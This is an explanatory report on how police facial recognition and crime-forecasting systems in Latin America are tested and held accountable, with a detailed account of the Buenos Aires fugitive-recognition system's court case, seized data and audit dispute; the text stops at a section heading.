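# How AI in public security programs in Latin America has been evaluated and held accountable

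## How police face matching and crime forecasting work, and how they can be tested

Since about 2018, police forces in Latin America have bought artificial intelligence (AI) software to recognise faces and predict where crime will happen. They mostly started using it before anyone had tested it. Live facial recognition scans people as they pass a camera and compares their faces with a list of wanted people. Investigators use face search after the event to compare a single photograph, such as a still from a shop's security camera, with a large stored collection of faces. Crime forecasting ranks places by expected crime so that commanders can decide where to send patrols.

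The newest regional count comes from Al Sur, a consortium of eleven civil-society and academic organisations. Its late-2025 survey covers 83 facial recognition initiatives in 15 countries, according to *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025), an article in the Argentine newspaper Clarín. Al Sur revisited 38 initiatives from its 2021 survey and added 45 new ones. The 2021 survey covered nine countries, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs sound alarm over facial recognition systems' lack of transparency*. The 83 initiatives include migration control as well as policing, and not all are in operation. The City of Buenos Aires's system for finding fugitives (the SRFP, by its Spanish initials), for example, is idle under a court order. Chile has the most active initiatives, followed by Brazil.

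That is a change from November 2022, when Caeiro's *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (2022) listed Chile among the countries that only had plans for facial recognition. Caeiro found deployments or trials in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Paraguay and Peru. Governments are still buying these systems. In August 2026, Pulso San Luis' *Cien cámaras rastrearán rostros en todo San Luis* (2026) reported a plan for 100 facial recognition cameras across the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí. In October, the Colombian city of Bucaramanga began installing more than 100 cameras that read faces and number plates, according to El Espectador's *Bucaramanga instala más de 100 cámaras con reconocimiento facial* (2026).

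### From the camera to the police station

A live system searches for faces on a watch list, which police usually build from arrest warrants and identity photographs. In Buenos Aires, security forces checked passers-by against Argentina's national database of fugitives, according to Chatham House. The software turns each photograph on the list into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face.

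When someone walks past a camera, the software finds the face in the video and makes a template of it in the same way. It compares this template with those on the watch list and gives each pair a similarity score. The system raises an alert if a score reaches the similarity threshold, which is chosen in advance. If no pair reaches it, British systems delete the person's data within seconds, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023). NIST, the US standards institute that runs the best-known tests of face recognition software, warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that the two images show the same person.

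The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) sets out a procedure for British forces to follow after an alert. An operator compares the two images and passes a plausible match to an officer on the street, who decides whether to approach the person. If the person's documents do not settle the matter, the police can check the person's identity and the warrant at the station.

The remedy for a wrongful police stop depends heavily on what went wrong, which the person stopped will probably not know. One possible error is a false alert, in which the system matches a stranger to someone on the watch list because the stranger's face scores above the threshold. The remedies are a stricter threshold, better cameras, better software or a more careful operator. A false alert can also harm the person on the watch list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation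 of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) points out that it can log that person as present at a place they did not visit.

A record error is a correct face match to a warrant that is expired, cancelled or attached to the wrong person. The error arises when officials compile the list. Better recognition software cannot fix it, and neither can an operator comparing the two photographs, because they do show the same face. In 2019, police in Buenos Aires held Guillermo Ibarrola for almost a week because, as Brodersen recounts, a fugitive had the same name. To guard against these errors, courts have to cancel old warrants promptly, and someone at the station has to read the original case file.

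A search can be unauthorised even when the software works correctly and the record is accurate. This happens when an official adds a face to the watchlist, or pulls a photograph from an identity database, to search for someone the law does not allow the system to look for. AgendAR's *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (2026) reports that officials presented the Buenos Aires system in 2019 as one that would search only for fugitives. An accuracy test cannot show whether police keep such a promise. To check that, an inspector needs a log of who searched for whom, when, and on what authority.

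### Why most alerts can be wrong

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison. A passer-by who is not on the watch list is compared with each of its N faces. The chance of no false match in any of these comparisons is (1−f)^N, so the chance of a false alert is 1−(1−f)^N. When this chance is small, it is very close to N times f. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula but warns that a significant minority of algorithms do not search by making N separate comparisons, and that for some of them the length of the list makes no difference. For algorithms in that minority, the chance of a false alert can be found only by a trial with the full list.

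Suppose, using invented figures, that a city has a watch list of 40,000 faces and software with a false match rate of 2.5 in a billion for each comparison. The chance of wrongly flagging an innocent passer-by is then 1 in 10,000, so a million passers-by produce about 100 false alerts. If 20 people in that million are wanted and the system catches 18 of them, the police receive 118 alerts, of which 18, or 15%, are correct. Despite the low error rates, an officer who acts on an alert will usually be facing the wrong person, because the base rate, the share of passers-by who are wanted, is so low.

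The invented figures are close to real ones. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Corsight software on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The crowds included 401 volunteers, most of whom walked past the cameras about ten times. To measure missed matches, the testers put the volunteers' photographs on the watch list with roughly 180,000 police custody images. To measure false alerts, they removed the volunteers' photographs and counted how often the software matched a volunteer to someone else on the list. The table gives the measured recognition rates. Its other two columns apply the measured false alert rates to the illustrative city, scaled down in proportion to a watch list of 40,000.

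| Similarity threshold | Wanted people recognised | False alerts per million passers-by | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | about 2,700 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 91.7% | about 1,200 | 1.6% |
| 55 | 89.3% | about 380 | 4.5% |
| 60 | 86.7% | about 110 | 13.5% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed matches. Between 45 and 60, the share of wanted people the system misses roughly doubles, from 6% to 13%, while false alerts fall to about one twenty-fourth. A strict setting therefore seems a good trade-off, but the bottom row calls for some caution because it is based on only two false alerts in about 4,000 walks.

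Police and their critics often quote error rates that seem to contradict each other, because some divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned and others by the total number of alerts. London's Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, prefers to divide by alerts, and found that 2,825 of the 3,140 alerts South Wales Police received were false, or 90%. Both calculations are legitimate, since the first gives a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged and the second helps show whether an alert is a good reason to stop somebody. Readers can work out both rates if a force publishes the number of faces scanned, the number of alerts and the number of alerts that proved correct.

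The 15% in the example also varies between deployments. London police made 962 arrests following deployments in the same year as those 10 false alerts, so their alerts must have been far more accurate than the ones in the example. Yet when the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, they got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Results depend heavily on who is on the watchlist and whether those people pass the camera.

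Police forces usually answer that a human checks every alert, but human reviewers also accept some false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of faces to 801 people without training. Most of the pairs showed two different people whom commercial software had scored as similar enough to match. At looser settings, where the software made between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000, the reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At strict settings, between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%, because the false matches that remained were close lookalikes, which people also find hard to tell apart. The reviewers also failed to accept a third of the true matches. If operators in the illustrative city did no better, they would accept about 21 of the 100 false alerts and miss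 6 of the 18 wanted people.

Real operators might do better or worse than the volunteers. Training should help, but operators work from frames of street video and know that the software has raised an alert, whereas the volunteers saw clean, passport-style photographs and did not know the software's result. The illustrative software also uses a far stricter setting than any in the experiment, and Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse at such settings.

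### Crime forecasting

Forecasting software divides a city map into a grid and estimates how much crime to expect in each cell. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) explains one widely used method, which comes from earthquake research. It adds a steady background level of crime for each place to a temporary boost from every recent crime nearby, which fades with time and distance as aftershocks do. The expected rate at place (x, y) and time t is μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − t_k, x − x_k, y − y_k), where μ is the background level and g is the boost from past crime number k. Other systems average the past counts in each cell, and in a field experiment in Pittsburgh this simpler method captured more crime on average than the more complex ones. All these systems learn from recorded crimes, because no complete list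 of actual crimes exists. A burglary enters the data only if the victim reports it or an officer comes across it, and *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that people report more when they regard the police as legitimate. A district where victims don't report crimes can therefore receive a low forecast and fewer patrols than its actual crime would justify.

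### Four questions an evaluation can answer

Evaluators can assess whether matches are accurate, whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, whether crime goes down, and whether the use is lawful. Each question needs different data, and answering one does not answer the others.

**Is the match accurate?** To count false alerts, an evaluator has to follow up every alert, including those that operators dismissed. Missed matches are harder to count because nobody knows which wanted people walked by unnoticed. The College of Policing states that a force can measure them only by putting known people, such as its own staff, on a test list and sending them past the cameras. Arrest totals don't measure missed matches. The test should also take place where the cameras are, because results vary with the setting. With the same software at the same threshold, the National Physical Laboratory got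 recognition rates from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) notes that testers have mostly used high-quality images, so a vendor's laboratory figures may differ even more from local results. Evaluators also need a standard for judging those results. The College's guideline is fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, but in the illustrative city that would permit nearly 1,000 false alerts for 18 correct ones.

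A crime forecast can be tested by counting how many later crimes fell inside the map cells the software flagged. Both the forecast and the count rely on police records, so a forecast can score well by predicting where people report crime rather than where it occurs.

*Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) argues that a single overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the British test, at a threshold of 45 and with the full list of 180,000, the overall false alert rate was 1.2%, but it was 0.12% for white volunteers, 3.5% for Black volunteers and 5% for Black women. At a threshold of 55 there were only seven false alerts, on three people, which was too few to compare groups. The London police's system wrongly flagged 10 people, eight of them Black, and the force replied that so small a sample proves nothing. That objection is statistically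 fair, but it would apply to any system whose errors are rare. Evaluators can produce enough errors to compare groups by testing with a looser threshold and a longer list than the police use, as the laboratory did.

They also need to know who is on the watch list. Lookalikes often come from the same demographic group, so a group that makes up much of the list will tend to set off more false alerts. A group whose members pass the cameras more often will also tend to set off more. NIST explains how to calculate these effects.

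Evaluators of crime forecasting software have to decide what to compare it with. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and compared forecasting software with ordinary maps of past crime. Both methods skewed patrols over time. The software was fairer and more accurate over the simulated period, but its bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last.

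Testing whether a tool reduces crime requires comparing places or periods with the tool to similar ones without it, and the comparison is most convincing when they are chosen at random. Akpinar and colleagues summarise two such trials of crime forecasting in US cities. In Shreveport, Louisiana, researchers found no statistical evidence that crime fell in the targeted places. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and by 24% in chronic ones, with no sign that it had moved nearby. The roughly 20,000 patrols there led to only four arrests, which suggests that arrest counts can be a misleading measure of such programs. Likewise, arrests of fugitives show that a camera system finds fugitives, but measuring its effect on robberies requires a separate comparison.

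Checking whether a system's use is lawful mostly means reading the law that authorises it, the contract, the watch list rules and the search logs. There should also be an impact assessment, written before deployment, which sets out the system's risks to privacy and other rights. Caeiro found that Buenos Aires and São Paulo went ahead on weak legal grounds and without proper human rights assessments, problems that a low error rate does not fix. In 2020 a British court held that South Wales Police lacked sufficiently clear guidelines for its facial recognition trials and could have done more to investigate possible discrimination. London's force later won its own case, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

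### Who can do the checking

Courts have the strongest powers. In much of Latin America, a person or organisation can bring an amparo, a fast court action to protect constitutional rights, and the judge can order officials to hand over records or suspend a system. But judges seldom have technical staff, so they depend on outside experts. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, can demand explanations but usually cannot compel a change. Legislatures can question ministers and write the rules, and public auditors can examine what a government paid and what it received.

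Where data protection authorities exist, they seem like the natural supervisors of these systems. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Mexico all have a data protection law and active police facial recognition, according to the International Bar Association's *Navigating the complexities of facial recognition for public security in Latin America*. Paraguay passed a data protection law in November 2025, but the local digital rights group TEDIC does not expect it to take effect until late 2027, according to its report *Con mi Cara No*.

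That leaves much of the work to researchers and campaigners, who have no right of entry. They file information requests, read contracts and collect press reports. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that the Brazilian research centre CESeC gathered 24 cases between 2019 and April 2025 in which, by the centre's account, facial recognition failed. Such a list proves that failures happen and can show what they have in common, but researchers cannot calculate an error rate from it because the police do not release the number of faces scanned and alerts raised. Vendors often keep the code and training data to themselves, so an outside tester may have to settle for a black-box audit, which compares a system's inputs and outputs without access to its code, model or training data. Even that requires permission to use the system.

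## Buenos Aires: the fugitive-recognition system and the ruling against it

In 2020 the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a digital rights group, brought an amparo against the Buenos Aires city government over its fugitive-recognition system (SRFP). Two residents and the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human rights organisation, later joined as claimants. The court could order access that outside researchers have to request. It inspected the police monitoring centre, ordered the seizure of the system's databases and had an expert compare them with the official list of fugitives. Judge Elena Liberatori set out the findings in *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2022), a judgment of the Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4, one of the city's administrative courts.

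### From the warrant to the camera

The city's Ministry of Justice and Security approved the SRFP on 24 April 2019, in Resolution 398/2019, and switched it on the next day. ODIA objected that only 22 calendar days had passed since the tender documents were published. This left little time to test the software on the city's own cameras. A senior ministry official wrote that staff had run tests beforehand to reduce the error rate. Liberatori noted that nobody had specified what those tests were or proved that they took place.

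When the court visited the monitoring centre, officials explained how the system worked. At seven every morning, the ministry's computers fetched the latest additions and removals from CONARC, the national database of warrants. CONARC supplied each wanted person's name, identity number, type of case and court, but no photograph. The computers therefore sent each new entry's identity number to RENAPER, the national registry that issues identity cards, which returned a photograph. The software then searched for those faces in the city's video. The ministry had 300 licences, which it could move among some 9,500 cameras, for example to cover a large event.

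When the software found a match, an operator at the monitoring centre radioed a trained officer, who stopped the person and checked their identity in view of the camera. The police then called the court named in the warrant, and the court decided whether to hold or release the person.

The system uses the identity number to link a warrant to a photograph. If a court clerk types the wrong number on a warrant, RENAPER sends back the photograph of whoever has that number. The system then searches for an innocent person, and the operator cannot catch the error in the record by comparing photographs.

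An annex to Resolution 398/2019 allowed the ministry to take from RENAPER only the data of people in CONARC whom a court had ordered detained. In late 2020 the legislature wrote the same limit into Law 5688, the city's public security law, which bars anyone from loading the image or biometric data of a person who is not in CONARC unless a court orders it. By then the ministry had suspended the SRFP because of the pandemic, so a ministry resolution was the system's only legal basis during its eleven months of regular use.

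CONARC is also broader than the word "fugitive" suggests. Besides arrest warrants, it holds declarations that someone failed to appear in court, requests to find out where someone lives, and summonses. CELS complained that the list included minors and people wanted for non-serious offences.

### Captures, wrongful stops and a disputed percentage

The City credited the SRFP with the capture of 1,648 people, who were handed over to the courts, in its first six months, up to 30 October 2019. Two years later it put the total at 2,048. That is about nine people a day up to the end of October 2019 and fewer than three a day from then until regular use ended in March 2020. The slowdown may be due to stricter settings, a shorter list of fugitives, fewer wanted people left to find, or other causes.

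The system found people with warrants, but neither these numbers nor Liberatori's judgment shows how many of them the police would have found without it. The court asked criminal judges how useful the system had been to them. Of the 17 courts whose answers the judgment cites, nine had not used it, five had no records or relevant data, and three called it useful or effective.

ODIA argued that the SRFP was only 53.87% effective, dividing the 1,648 people handed over by 3,059 alerts. But the count of alerts ends on 15 August 2019, while the count of people continues to 30 October. If alerts had continued at the same rate until the end of October, there would have been about 5,100, and the same calculation would have given about 32%. That figure is only illustrative, because the City says it adjusted the system in September.

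Even if the dates matched, the ratio would not measure accuracy. An alert may not lead to a capture because the software picked the wrong face, because a judge had already cancelled the warrant, or because the person got on a train before an officer arrived. One person can also set off several alerts, and a hand-over counts as a success even if the court released the person an hour later.

An official note offers a better clue. CELS cited it, according to the later appeal ruling, the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023). Alongside the 1,648 hand-overs, the note lists 141 "false positives". CELS described these as people who had no warrant against them but whom the police had detained because of an error by the tool. If each person set off one alert, more than 1,200 alerts remain unexplained. The City could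 have explained them by publishing what happened after each alert.

The City and the head of the national registry that runs CONARC used "false positive" to mean different things. The City told the court that nobody had been detained because of a false positive. Yet it also described a procedure in which an officer stops a person, finds that the details do not match, reports a false positive and lets the person go. The City evidently did not count such a stop as a detention. The registry head used the term for wrongful arrests caused by bad court data, which are record errors.

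Most of the documented harm came from record errors. The best-known victim is Guillermo Ibarrola, whom police held for almost a week in 2019 because a fugitive had the same name. The suspension order by Judge Roberto Gallardo, who first had the case, cites an August 2019 press report about a man jailed for six days, which matches Ibarrola's detention (Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 2, *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. sobre otros procesos incidentales*, 2022). The press report attributed the detention to the facial recognition system, but the cause was a record error.

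The city ombudsman's office found the same pattern when it looked into complaints. In most of the wrongful detentions it verified, the identity number on the warrant was wrong. Both judges retell five of its cases, all from the system's first months:

- On 7 May 2019 police stopped a man at Retiro underground station over a warrant for somebody with a different surname. Letters went out to correct the error, but the warrant was still in CONARC under his number six months later.
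- Police stopped another man twice over a case that was not his. The first stop lasted several hours and the second about two.
- A woman stopped on 31 May spent an hour proving that the warrant was for someone else. A court had dropped the case against the real suspect five weeks earlier, and the entry was still there in September.
- On 25 June police held a person for more than three hours, and took fingerprints and photographs, over an armed robbery case from 2002. That entry also survived into September.
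- On 10 July eight officers ran after a woman at Retiro and held her for an hour over an order that, according to the information the ombudsman received, the court had already cancelled.

In at least three of these cases, the false entry stayed in the database for months after the mistake was discovered, so the same person could have set off another alert on their next trip to work. The arrest procedure included a call to the court as a safeguard, which probably kept most of these stops short. But nothing in the procedure ensured that the database was corrected after an officer on the platform discovered a mistake.

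There is less evidence of mistakes by the software. Gallardo cited a press report that police detained a woman because she looked like a wanted person, which would be a false alert. The 141 "false positives" may include more such cases, but without a breakdown the number is unknown.

### Oversight that existed on paper

Resolution 398/2019 invited the ombudsman's office to audit the SRFP and gave the ministry 30 days to arrange an agreement. The parties signed one in March 2020, almost eleven months after the system launched and a few weeks before it was suspended. Liberatori's judgment records that other safeguards fared worse.

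| Safeguard | Its task | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman's office | Audit the SRFP and receive technical information from the ministry every year | Made visits and investigated complaints, but did not receive the yearly information |
| Special commission of the city legislature | Monitor the video surveillance systems | Not set up, more than a year after the law created it |
| Register of personal databases | List every city database of personal data | No entry for facial recognition or video surveillance |
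| Ministry's internal auditor | Review the ministry's own programs | No involvement |
| Impact assessment | Identify risks to privacy and other rights before launch | None produced |
| University of La Plata | Audit the SRFP under an agreement of April 2021 | No final report filed with the court |

The ombudsman's office was the only one of these to accomplish much. It had no power to stop the system and lacked the technical information for a proper audit. Still, its staff documented the wrongful stops that both judges relied on, and in August 2020 they warned the legislature that they could not rule out a continuing high rate of wrongful detentions. They also recommended a prior study that followed official guidance on impact assessments. When the court asked the ministry whether it had ever done such a study, the ministry did not answer.

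The city also coordinated poorly with the agencies that supplied the data. The registry that runs CONARC told the court that it had no agreement with the city's ministry and that the legislature had not consulted it about the 2020 law. The ministry did have an agreement with RENAPER, signed in February 2019. The city's constitution gives the legislature the power to approve or reject agreements with other governments, but the RENAPER agreement had never reached the responsible committee.

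In November 2019 CONARC's managers acknowledged that some warrants had no identity number and that others had details that did not match RENAPER's. In October 2020 they suspended the service to purge the database, cutting it from 46,000 records to 33,000. The City said instead that it had helped remove minor offences and reduce the number from 46,000 to 19,000. The 2020 purge came seven months after regular use of the SRFP had ended, so the system had run almost entirely on the longer list.

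### The inspection and the suspension

A public prosecutor advised that the claimants' case for a suspension was weak. The prosecutor saw nothing disproportionate in a system that held biometric data only on people in CONARC, and accepted that the known mistakes came from court records. Gallardo agreed that the evidence was insufficient, but he began gathering more in October 2021 instead of rejecting the request. He asked ministries, courts, the legislature and the ombudsman for reports, and arranged to see the system for himself.

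The City responded by asking the appeal court to remove the judge for bias, because he had ordered evidence that neither side had requested. The appeal court refused in December 2021. It held that a judge may collect the facts needed for a decision without taking sides.

By then he had already visited the monitoring centre, on 3 November 2021. The security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, told him that the SRFP had been off since April 2020 because face masks made it unreliable. D'Alessandro and his staff insisted that no one could choose whom to search for. When asked whether an employee could type in an identity number and get a face, the undersecretary for technology, Gastón Navarro, said the connection to RENAPER did not allow it. D'Alessandro recalled a missing child who was thought to have come to the city by train. He said the child's parents, an ombudsman and a juvenile judge had all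 wanted to use the cameras, but the ministry had not found a way to do it within the rules.

The people under inspection ran this demonstration with the system switched off. It gave Judge Gallardo a clear description of the design and a set of precise statements to test. To test them, he asked the national justice ministry for the list of people in CONARC, and asked RENAPER for a log of everyone whose data the city's ministry had requested.

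RENAPER had logged some 9.9 million queries, far more than the number of people in CONARC, which was about 35,000 at the launch and about 40,000 when the ministry replied. Gallardo searched the log for well-known names and found the president, Alberto Fernández, and the vice-president, Cristina Fernández, along with party leaders from across the political spectrum, journalists, business owners, a judge and Estela de Carlotto, head of the Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo. The log lists more than 70 dates for the president, including every day from 16 to 25 August 2020. The two residents who had joined the lawsuit also found themselves in the log, as did their lawyer.

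On 11 April 2022 Gallardo suspended the SRFP with an interim order. Such an order requires a plausible claim and a danger in waiting for the final judgment. He found the claim plausible because the oversight bodies were missing or received too little information, the list was unreliable, nobody had assessed the impact on rights, and the public had had no say. The danger was that D'Alessandro wanted to use the system again once people stopped wearing masks. The order did little harm to the City in the meantime because the system was officially off.

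Gallardo also ordered the Airport Security Police, a federal force, to seize the system's data from the monitoring centre and the ministry. CELS had asked for a federal force to ensure impartiality, and for secrecy until the seizure so that nobody could destroy evidence. Gallardo was removed from the case later in 2022, and Liberatori replaced him. She used the evidence he had collected, and she also had the expert's report, which he did not. Much of her reasoning repeats his order almost word for word, so the two decisions are less independent than they look.

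### What the seized data showed

Pablo Kaplan, an officer of the Airport Security Police, completed the report in July 2022. Two officers of the city's own police observed his work and joined in his conclusions, which makes it hard to dismiss the findings as biased against the city.

#### The registry queries

The total of almost 10 million queries drew the most attention. RENAPER counted 9,392,372 from 25 April 2019 to 20 December 2021 and another 507,911 up to 9 March 2022. That is a period of nearly three years, though both judges wrote that it was less than two. The queries up to December 2021 covered 7,087,359 different identity numbers, roughly one for every six people in Argentina.

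The number of people searched matters more than the number of queries, because it shows that the ministry was looking up vast numbers of people who were not on the fugitive list. Repeated checks of the same 40,000 fugitives could produce 10 million queries within a year, but those queries could not cover 7 million different people.

RENAPER's log does not show which of the city ministry's queries were made for the SRFP. RENAPER explained that it had a single connection with the ministry and one log for all queries sent through it. The log does not record the purpose of a query or which of the ministry's systems sent it. It may therefore combine the morning update of the fugitive list with identity checks in ordinary criminal investigations and unauthorized searches.

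The expert's figures suggest that very little of this traffic ended up in the SRFP, whose table of people had 40,689 entries. Kaplan compared that table with RENAPER's log and reported about 7.05 million numbers that appeared in only one of them. The judgment's wording puts these numbers in the SRFP's table, which is too small to hold them, so they must have been in RENAPER's log. About 7.05 million of the 7.09 million people looked up were therefore absent from the SRFP, and the cameras were not searching for 7 million people. Kaplan had confirmed that the queries came from the ministry, but Liberatori went too far when she wrote that he had confirmed an exorbitant transfer of data to feed the SRFP.

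Even on this narrower reading, the log is troubling, because an official who can look up the president's photograph ten days in a row without recording a reason can do the same to anyone. Some of those queries may have been legitimate, and the court could have identified them if the log had included the purpose of each query.

#### People who were not in CONARC

The search table is better evidence of unauthorised searches, because it lists the people the system was searching for. Kaplan found 8,045 identity numbers there that did not appear in the CONARC files the court had received. He also found a mismatch of 7,414 numbers in the file the ministry used to request photographs from RENAPER. Liberatori added the two figures and concluded that 15,459 people had been loaded into the system without legal basis.

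The sum probably counts many people twice, because the request file fed the search table. Based on these figures, the number of different people is between 8,045 and 15,459, and even the lower number is a fifth of the table.

Some of those people may have had a valid warrant at the time. The justice ministry supplied one list of people in CONARC on launch day and another of people in the database when the ministry replied to the court. Someone who was added in mid-2019 and removed in the 2020 purge might be on neither list. Liberatori does not discuss this possibility. The court would have needed CONARC's full history of additions and removals to distinguish searches whose warrants had since expired from searches that never had one.

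That explanation does not account for 84 entries that had "INTERPOL" where the name of a court should have been. Of these, 46 listed no other reason for the search. The photographs bore the watermark of Peru's identity registry, and none of the people were in CONARC. An automatic process that copied CONARC and fetched faces from Argentina's registry could not have produced these entries. Somebody had loaded them by hand, which officials had told the judge was impossible. These people may well have been wanted abroad, but the rules required a court order, and the data did not show one.

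#### Missing traces

Kaplan could not establish who had done what in the system. Seventeen accounts had administrator rights, and the list of users included generic names such as "Admin", "Testing" and "temporal" that he could not link to real people. He also found gaps in the automatic numbering of the records and inferred that someone had manually and permanently deleted 356 people from the search table. Such gaps can also appear when a database fails to save a new record, so the exact number is uncertain. If he was right, nobody can now find out who those people were or why the police wanted them.

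The system's record of detections also conflicts with the ministry's account, showing continuous use until 22 March 2020 and then occasional use until 12 December 2020, eight months after the ministry said it had switched the SRFP off. The purpose of the later use is unknown. Maintenance or testing would be an innocent explanation, but the court had no document to support either.

Kaplan's last finding was that the search table still contained people whom no court was looking for, including a man whose face the system was still searching for at the time of the report. Kaplan and the two observers concluded that the SRFP made errors when adding, changing and removing records, and that it still contained leftovers from software development that should have been removed before launch. This bears on the wrongful stops because it shows that record errors came partly from the City's own system,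 and not only from the courts that filled in the warrants.

### The City's defence

The City first argued that there was no case to decide, because the claimants had not shown that the SRFP had harmed them personally and because the choice of crime-fighting tools belongs to elected politicians. The courts rejected the argument about personal harm because the city's constitution lets any resident bring an amparo over collective rights, and the system affects everyone who walks past a camera.

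The City said the system compared faces only with those of people wanted by the courts and stored no images unless there was a match. It also said the system could not identify the whole population, because it could hold no more than 100,000 records, and that arrests were made only after a call to the court. It blamed the mistakes on CONARC and on courts that had sent in wrong details, and said it had no control over either. According to the City, there had been no false positives since some adjustments in September 2019.

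The evidence supports some of these claims. The expert's count of 40,689 people is consistent with the claim about capacity, most of the documented wrongful stops trace back to court records, and all five stops that the judges describe in detail happened before September 2019. But the claim of zero errors is not credible as a description of face matching, because any similarity threshold lets some lookalikes through. The City weakened that claim further by stating that the software had no margin of error because it identified biometric data and not mere resemblance.

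The City also admitted that it could not explain how the software recognised faces, although it vouched for the software's accuracy. It had licensed the service from a company called Danaide, did not own the source code, and said that the developer would not reveal it.

The City defended the registry queries by citing its agreement with RENAPER, which allowed the ministry to look people up for tasks that prosecutors and courts had requested, and when preventing or investigating crimes. The City also said that RENAPER had sent ordinary photographs, which become biometric data only when facial recognition software processes them.

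Liberatori dismissed the point about photographs because the images had gone into a face-matching engine. That reasoning applies to the 40,689 people in the search table, but not to the millions who were never in it. She also read the agreement as covering only the searches that the SRFP's rules allowed. Its wording is wider, because detectives investigate many people who are not in CONARC. The City's explanation could therefore account for a good share of the queries. A breakdown by case or department would have made that explanation far more convincing, but nothing in her judgment suggests that the City offered one.

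Her answer on CONARC was stronger. The City had chosen to build a system that relied exclusively on that list, so it could not disclaim responsibility for the list's faults. Errors that do little damage in a database that officials consult occasionally become dangerous when the database is used with 300 cameras all day. She held that the City had to evaluate the system as a whole and set up a way to catch such errors before they led to an arrest.

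### What the courts held unconstitutional

On 7 September 2022, Liberatori declared Article 1 of Resolution 398/2019, which had put the SRFP into operation, unconstitutional because the City had implemented the system without the legal safeguards for personal rights. She stated that the violation lay in the premature launch, not in the SRFP itself. She found that the City had launched the system with a faulty list and without a working commission, adequate information for the ombudsman, an impact assessment or public participation.

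Liberatori did not strike down the articles of Law 5688 that regulate the SRFP, which the claimants had also challenged, so her ruling did not outlaw facial recognition itself. CELS had argued that scanning everybody's face to find a few fugitives is disproportionate however well it is done, and that the software makes more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. Liberatori did not rule on whether mass scanning can be proportionate, and Kaplan's examination had covered data and access, not error rates for different groups. On her reasoning, the government could resume using the system if it fixed the faults she listed.

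She also annulled everything the ministry had done with the SRFP without a verifiable court order. This did not affect captures based on a genuine warrant. The annulment concerns unauthorised searches, while the defects in oversight concern the whole program.

Her conditions for a restart were less clear. In her reasoning, she called for functioning oversight bodies, a register of the system's data, a prior impact assessment and a public debate. Her formal order mentions only the oversight bodies, namely the legislature's commission and the ombudsman's office. Read literally, the order would have let the City restart the SRFP without assessing its effects on the people it scanned.

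The claimants, the City and the public prosecutor all appealed. On 28 April 2023, the appeal court ruled and set conditions for restarting the system. The dispute then turned to how to audit the software and, in 2026, to a decision on the restart.

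## Buenos Aires: the dispute over how to audit the system

On 28 April 2023 the appeal court rejected appeals by the City and the public prosecutor and upheld Liberatori's ruling, as Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) reported. Before restarting the SRFP, the City had to have it audited, set up a control mechanism and assess its effect on privacy, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court*. The audit was meant to show whether the system affects some groups more than others, for example by mistaking their members for fugitives more often. The court's expert had not measured this.

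### A licence to another company's software

Neither the City nor its contractor, Danaide, owned the SRFP's code. AgendAR reports that when an audit was raised in about October 2025, Danaide said it could not provide any information. It had only a commercial licence to another company's system, which it passed on to customers without knowing how the system worked internally. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* names NtechLab, a Russian company, as the reported supplier of the recognition technology. A judge could order the City to explain the software, but the City would have had to ask Danaide, and Danaide would have had to ask a developer that was not a party to the lawsuit.

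Tomás Pomar, the president of ODIA, told AgendAR that nobody knew what the City had bought or who had made it. In his view, governments that rent proprietary software become mere users of it and can no longer audit it. The lawyer Margarita Trovato made a similar point in Perfil's *RDI* (2026). Costa, in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, criticises the appeal ruling for two "blind spots": the way the City contracted for the software and the professional secrecy around it. The court had demanded an audit without addressing the contract that obstructed it.

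Some kinds of audit are possible even when the code is secret. NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory test face recognition software without reading its code. Testers need a working copy of the software, control over the similarity threshold and a record of the scores. A reseller could supply all three without understanding the software, if its licence allowed it.

### Three kinds of audit

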